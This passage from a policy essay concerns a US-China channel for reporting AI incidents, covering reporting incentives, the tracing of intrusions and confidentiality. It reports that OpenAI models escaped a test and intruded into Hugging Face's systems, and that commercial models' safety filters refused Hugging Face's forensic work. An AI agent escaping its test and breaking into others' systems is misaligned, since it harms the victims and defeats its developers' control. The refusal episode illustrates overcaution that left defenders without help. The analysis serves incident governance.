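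Matters got worse in November, when the US Commerce Department tightened controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. This was two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quoted Guo Shan of Hutong Research, who thought the chance of AI safety talks had probably narrowed since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said Beijing could see an internal fight in Washington and did not know whom to talk to.

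American officials have suspicions too. Bessent said Chinese open models with 80% or 90% of the power of American ones were available worldwide "without guardrails". An official who believes that may expect Beijing to use the channel to learn about American systems while Chinese developers keep releasing such models. Washington might also send most of the notices at first, since American laboratories have disclosed most of the known incidents, and Chinese newspapers would gladly publish the list if it leaked.

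A narrow form addresses part of this problem. The steps in a notice should concern only the receiver's own networks, so that neither government can use an incident to ask the other to stop training a model or delay a release. The two governments should discuss chips and the pace of development elsewhere. Greer's decision to keep chip controls out of the September talks helps protect the channel from that dispute, although it leaves Lee's question unanswered.

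Guo's complaint should instead be addressed by giving the channel to technical offices that stay in place when ministers quarrel. Neither country has an obvious candidate. According to Delo, the main American agency for testing AI has a yearly budget of only $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. In China, several ministries and agencies share AI oversight, and many of the best specialists work in research institutes that cannot demand a company's logs. With their present staff and powers, these offices would struggle to write the follow-up information within 24 hours.

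## What to do when a government stays silent

A government may send nothing after an AI incident, even with a good form and a well-staffed office. It may not know that the incident happened, which only better domestic monitoring can fix. Or it may know but fear lost trade or blame, or want to protect a secret that the notice would reveal. In those cases, other governments can make silence riskier or reporting less harmful to the government that reports.

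### Why governments stay silent

Governments are often unaware of incidents, even where officials mean well. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, which drew on the experience of field epidemiologists, found that local health offices often lacked the staff, laboratory tests and time to pass on reports promptly. The epidemiologists also described political and bureaucratic barriers, so someone in the country may know of an outbreak even when the national government does not.

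A government can also choose not to find out about incidents. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014) argue in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* that a country with few incentives to report will not run its disease surveillance effectively. Similarly, a government that lets AI developers keep incidents to themselves has no information to withhold from other governments. Paul Triolo told VOA that Washington and Beijing would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents.

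Governments have long feared the economic losses that can follow from reporting an outbreak. After India reported plague in 1994, other countries cancelled flights and refused Indian goods, which cost India well over a billion dollars by most estimates. Governments that did not report outbreaks cited such losses to justify their silence, according to *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases*. *Concealing Disease* examined how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, and found that both unwillingness and lack of capacity delayed reports.

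*Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* gives more reason to hope that rules can help. It measured how far the WHO's reports lagged behind those on ProMED, the doctors' mailing list, and found that adoption of the 2005 health regulations was associated with a shorter lag. But the lag had already fallen sharply in 2003, the year of SARS, and the paper acknowledges that this may have distorted its results.

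Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) gives the fullest treatment of secrecy. They call information sensitive if its wide release would let others change their behaviour in ways that hurt whoever disclosed it, and they call that harm an "adaptation cost". During the wars in Yugoslavia, for example, Germany published drone photographs of mass graves. Serbian leaders learned what the drones could see and went back to destroy the graves. Carnegie and Carson say a government faces a "disclosure dilemma" when it has useful information but would suffer from releasing it.

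A notice about an AI agent can also have adaptation costs, since a rival might copy the agent's method of attack. But Carnegie and Carson mainly consider governments and companies that gain from sharing information because it incriminates a rival or clears their own name. A government that reports its own accident incriminates itself, so it needs some other reason to share the information.

### The reporting inequality

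A government that knows about an incident has reason to report it when

p × F + H > D

- p is the probability that others will discover the incident and trace it to the state.
- F is what the state loses if they do so after it has kept silent, including the extra blame for concealment.
- H is the help it gains by reporting.
- D is the cost of disclosure: lost trade, blame, retaliation and revealed secrets.

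The probability p is the chance that others notice the incident multiplied by the chance that they then trace it. The two invented cases below have the same F and D, in arbitrary units.

| | Radioactive release | AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that others notice | 95% | 50% |
| Chance that they then trace it to the state | 100% | 30% |
| Chance of being found out (p) | 95% | 15% |
| Loss if found out after silence (F) | 100 | 100 |
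| Expected loss from silence (p × F) | 95 | 15 |
| Help gained by reporting (H) | 10 | 5 |
| Cost of disclosure (D) | 40 | 40 |
| Result | 105 is more than 40, so the state reports | 20 is less than 40, so it stays silent |

Neighbours' monitoring stations make a large radioactive release almost impossible to hide. In an AI incident, a foreign company may notice strange logins without knowing whose system made them. A government does better by reporting than by staying silent only if others can trace more than 70% of the incidents they notice. Harsher consequences are a poor substitute for better tracing. If the chance of being found out (p) stays at 15%, the loss from being found out would have to rise from 100 to more than 233 before reporting became the better choice, and none of the older regimes sets any penalty.

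Meningitis in Africa comes close to testing the inequality, because the harm from reporting and the help for countries that reported changed at different times. In 1987 an outbreak struck the Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. Saudi Arabia then required pilgrims to be vaccinated, at a price many could not afford, and reportedly concentrated its checks on travellers from countries where the disease was common. From 1996 an international group set up by the WHO supplied cheap vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic, so countries that reported could now get help.

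Laxminarayan and colleagues compared the reports that 54 African countries sent to the WHO. After the Saudi requirement, the share of countries reporting any meningitis fell by about five percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend. Under the vaccine scheme, it rose by about six points a year. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, did not change significantly. With measles as a control, the rise remained clear, but the fall shrank to 3.4 points a year and was only weakly significant.

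Their data are also evidence about p. Twenty-one countries lie in the "meningitis belt", where epidemics recur so often that nobody would believe a report of no cases. Most of these countries kept reporting after 1988, while reporting dropped steeply outside the belt, where a denial was more plausible. Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that an observational study cannot prove causation, and that the WHO standardised its reporting methods when the vaccine scheme began. But better methods should have helped countries in the belt most, and reporting rose more outside it.

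The inequality is less reliable in the first hours of an incident. In 2022, India could be fairly sure that Pakistan's radar had seen its stray missile, so p was close to 100%, but India took two days to admit the launch. Officials may have needed that time to establish the facts and get permission. The person who decides also faces different consequences from the state. A minister may lose office by disclosing an accident today, whereas exposure next year may hurt a successor. A government may also stay silent only until p rises. Iran admitted shooting down flight 752 after other governments and a video had pointed to a missile.

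### How others could find out

An investigator of an AI intrusion may want to know which machines it came from, which model was involved, who was running it, and whether a government ordered it. The last is by far the hardest to prove. But if the duty to notify falls on the country where the system was running, as proposed earlier, another government needs to prove only the system's location to show that a notice was due.

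| Source | What it can establish | Link to a particular state's system |
|---|---|---|
| Victims' logs | What the intruder did, when, and from which addresses | Weak |
| Cloud providers' records | Which customer rented the machines | Strong if the customer gave a true identity |
| Model providers' records | Which account gave the model its instructions | Strong for hosted models, none for open-weight models run elsewhere |
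| Security firms | Similarities to earlier attacks | Moderate, after weeks or months |
| Outside evaluators | Whether a given model tends to behave this way | Weak without the developer's records |
| Whistleblowers | Who ran the system and who knew | Strong if others can check the account |
| Public incident databases | Similar cases elsewhere | None of their own |

The Hugging Face intrusion shows that a victim's logs can reveal what happened in an attack without revealing who was responsible. The company reconstructed the attack from its logs and separated real damage from decoy activity. Yet when it disclosed the intrusion, it did not know which model was responsible, or whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one. OpenAI named its own models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

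Hugging Face had difficulty reading the logs. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. A small hospital or port authority probably could not have done that, so governments should arrange suitable tools for their cyber response teams before an incident. This American company's use of a Chinese model also shows that identifying the model behind an attack may not identify the attacker, because anyone in the world may have been running it.

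An address in a log usually leads to a hosting company, whose billing and network records can identify the customer. Attackers often rent servers under false names through resellers. A developer whose agent escaped by accident had no reason to do this, so accidents should be easier to trace than attacks. But police seeking records from abroad normally rely on legal-assistance treaties, which can take months, and the hosting company may delete its network logs before the request reaches it. If a state runs its agents in its own data centre, no outside company has records that identify it.

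The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention partly addresses slow requests by letting one country ask another to have a provider preserve data for at least 60 days while the formal request goes through. The United States is a party and China is not, but the two governments could include the same provision in the terms of their channel.

Companies that host AI models can search their customers' instructions and the models' responses, which are better evidence than anything in the victim's logs. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft closed accounts that they linked to hacking groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But these companies know much less about who used an account than about what the account did, and Beijing is unlikely to accept an American company's word on who it was. They also have an obvious reason to keep quiet when the model escaped from one of their own tests.

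Security firms have had the most practice at naming the states behind cyberattacks. In 2013 the American firm Mandiant used years of evidence from many victims to trace a long series of thefts to a Chinese military unit in Shanghai. Investigators look for reused code, familiar servers, language errors and regular working hours. But an AI agent can write new code for each target, in any language and at any time of day. Attackers can also plant false clues, as Russian military hackers did in 2018 when they disrupted the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software that resembled North Korea's.

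Firms working inside a developer's network can be much more certain, but only the developer can let them in. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of what the models did in both companies' networks. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess the models' behaviour. Outside evaluators can test whether a model acts similarly in a similar situation, but without the records of the original run, this would show only that the model could have been responsible. A government hiding an incident at a state laboratory would not let in evaluators or security firms.

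A whistleblower can name the system and the officials who knew about it, which no one else can do. Outsiders still have to verify the account, and whistleblowers in secret programmes face severe risks. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who gave a British newspaper photographs of Israel's nuclear weapons plant in 1986, served 18 years in prison. No channel should depend on people willing to accept that risk. Public incident databases rely on other sources to identify who was responsible, though an analyst might use them to spot that several countries had suffered the same unexplained intrusion.

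Intelligence agencies may know more than any of these sources, but they face the disclosure dilemma most acutely. If American spies discovered that an AI agent in an American hospital's network belonged to a Chinese ministry, saying so could reveal to the ministry how they found out. Removing the sensitive details from the accusation would make it safer to publish but, as Carnegie and Carson point out, less credible.

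A government with incomplete evidence should therefore ask before it accuses, using the victim's version of the form. Asking reveals little about its sources and forces the other government to admit the incident, lie about it or conspicuously refuse to answer. A false denial, once exposed, would harm that government more than silence. Meanwhile, the victim's government can warn other countries about the addresses without naming a suspect.

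### Making a notice cheaper

Better detection raises p. Four other measures affect H and D. To see how much each could achieve, suppose that the 40 the state loses by disclosing in the invented AI case consists of 15 from public blame and lost business, 15 from retaliation and 10 from revealed secrets. As before, the state loses 15 on average if it stays silent and gains help worth 5 if it discloses.

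| Measure, if it works perfectly | Reasons to report (p × F + H) | Cost of disclosure (D) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 40 | Silence |
| More technical help, worth 15 instead of 5 | 30 | 40 | Silence |
| Confidential receipt | 20 | 25 | Silence |
| Promise not to retaliate | 20 | 25 | Silence |
| Confidential receipt and the promise together | 20 | 10 | Report |

The numbers are made up, but real measures are also likely to work only in combination. The table leaves out treating a notice as evidence of good faith because doing so affects several terms at once.

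#### Technical help

In the meningitis scheme, help with the disease probably made governments more willing to report it. For AI incidents, the value of help depends on whether the agent is still active. If copies are running on servers in several countries, the state responsible needs other governments to shut them down, and their help may be worth far more than 15. If the agent stopped weeks ago, as in the Medicare breach, other governments have almost nothing to offer, and the state is most tempted to stay silent.

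Governments could abuse offers of help in two ways. A government might exaggerate an incident to get expensive assistance. The vaccine scheme guarded against this by requiring evidence that weekly cases in the affected districts had crossed a set threshold, and an AI channel could ask for log extracts. A government might also withhold information to bargain for help, as Indonesia did when it made access to vaccines a condition of sharing H5N1 influenza samples. A government should never make its first notice of an incident conditional on help.

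The greater worry between Washington and Beijing is that the government offering help would use the opportunity to spy, and neither would let the other's engineers near its laboratories. The helper could instead shut down servers on its own territory and send the other government the servers' addresses and activity logs, which requires no access to that government's systems. For further help, that government could hire a private security firm from a country both sides tolerate.

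#### Confidential receipt

Carnegie and Carson recommend confidentiality as the remedy. An international body receives the sensitive information, checks it, and shares its conclusions without the details. The war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia did this with national intelligence. Under its new procedures, it held closed hearings and used intelligence only as a lead to other evidence. The United States then supplied material that helped the tribunal indict Slobodan Milošević. By Carnegie and Carson's count, almost half of international organisations have some kind of confidentiality process. The International Monetary Fund, for example, uses three classification levels for its most sensitive banking documents.

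This solution fits a central body much better than a direct line. When the United States notifies Beijing directly, the government that receives the secret is the one most likely to exploit it. Confidentiality on a direct line can protect the sender from newspapers, investors and its own legislature, but not from the rival. The table therefore removes the 15 for public blame but keeps the 10 for revealed secrets.

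It also protects only as long as nobody leaks. Suppose both governments have promised confidentiality and ruled out retaliation. The expected loss from disclosure is then 10, plus 15 times the probability of a leak, and the state reports if it puts that probability below two thirds. If it only half believes the promise not to retaliate, the limit falls to one in six. Carnegie and Carson stress that organisations are slow to earn a reputation for keeping secrets. A new channel between rivals would start without one.

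A government can abuse confidentiality by choosing what to share. As Carnegie and Carson put it, states can "turn the spigot of sensitive information on and off" to steer scrutiny towards others. On an AI channel, a government might report every embarrassing incident at a private company and none at its military laboratories. It might also send a confidential notice to stop the receiver from warning a third country. The remedy for this is to always let the receiver pass on protective steps, and to end confidentiality if the danger spreads, much as the WHO may release a government's information under certain conditions.

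Selective reporting is harder to prevent, because nobody outside the government can tell how many incidents it has left out. A regular exchange of near misses would help a little, because other governments would notice if one reported nothing about an entire category of systems for a long time.

#### A promise not to retaliate

International health law has long asked states to report disease and, in return, asked other states to limit measures that harm trade. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* describes these as the two principles of the system that followed the first international sanitary conference in 1851. According to *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions*, the revision of the health regulations that began in 1995 aimed to strengthen both after outbreaks of cholera in Peru, plague in India and Ebola in Zaire. But governments did not keep to the second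 principle. About a quarter of states imposed trade or travel barriers during the 2009 influenza pandemic and again during the Ebola epidemic of 2014, and southern Africa faced flight bans over the Omicron variant.

A travel ban looks the same whether a government imposes it from caution or spite. An AI incident channel could distinguish protection from retaliation more clearly. Blocking the agent's addresses, disconnecting an affected system or suspending one developer's access to it would count as protection. Tariffs, sanctions, export controls and prosecution of the engineers who reported the incident would count as retaliation.

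Between the United States and China, even this distinction would be hard to draw. More tension is likely before their trade truce reaches its January deadline, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. If Washington tightened chip controls a week after a Chinese notice, Beijing could not tell whether the notice was the reason. A written promise would be strongest if the receiving government had to declare, when it next took such a measure, that the notice had played no part. Its officials could still lie in that declaration, but they would have to do so on the record.

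An obvious way to abuse a promise of leniency is to attack first and notify afterwards. American aviation has a good model for limiting this. Pilots who break a safety rule can report it to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lesson. If they report within ten days, the aviation regulator waives the penalty, provided that the violation was unintentional, was neither a crime nor an accident, and was the pilot's first in five years. A similar promise for AI incidents could set a deadline, exclude deliberate acts and require a clean record.

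The analogy is limited because the regulator can investigate a pilot and decide whether the violation was deliberate, but no authority can do this for two rival governments. The victim would have to decide for itself, and could get it wrong by mistake or on purpose. The promise also should not affect compensation. A port that has to rebuild 40 servers should not bear the cost just because the other government reported the incident.

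#### Notice as evidence of good faith

A prompt notice can change how the victim understands an intrusion. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police. When OpenAI acknowledged responsibility, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record. OpenAI also pledged to support a joint investigation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). But these are two American companies with reasons to stay on good terms. A defence ministry would be harder to persuade, and LaRoche doubts how Washington or Beijing could show that an intrusion was not an attack.

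A notice is stronger evidence of an accident when fewer attackers would send a false one. Suppose a government thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. If 60% of governments with an accident would send a notice and 20% of attackers would send a false one, receiving a notice raises the probability of an accident from 50% to 75%, and silence lowers it to 33%. If the notice must include the agent's addresses and a list of stolen passwords, perhaps only 5% of attackers would risk sending one, and receiving it would raise the probability of an accident to 92%.

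It works best to presume that a government sending a notice is acting in good faith unless evidence shows otherwise. The presumption should be stronger when the notice arrives before the victim has noticed anything, because the sender gave up a real chance of escaping discovery, and weaker when the notice follows a question or a newspaper report.

An adversary might exploit the presumption by reporting several small, genuine accidents to build trust, then passing off an attack as another accident. The receiver should therefore check every notice as carefully as the first, however reliable the sender has been.
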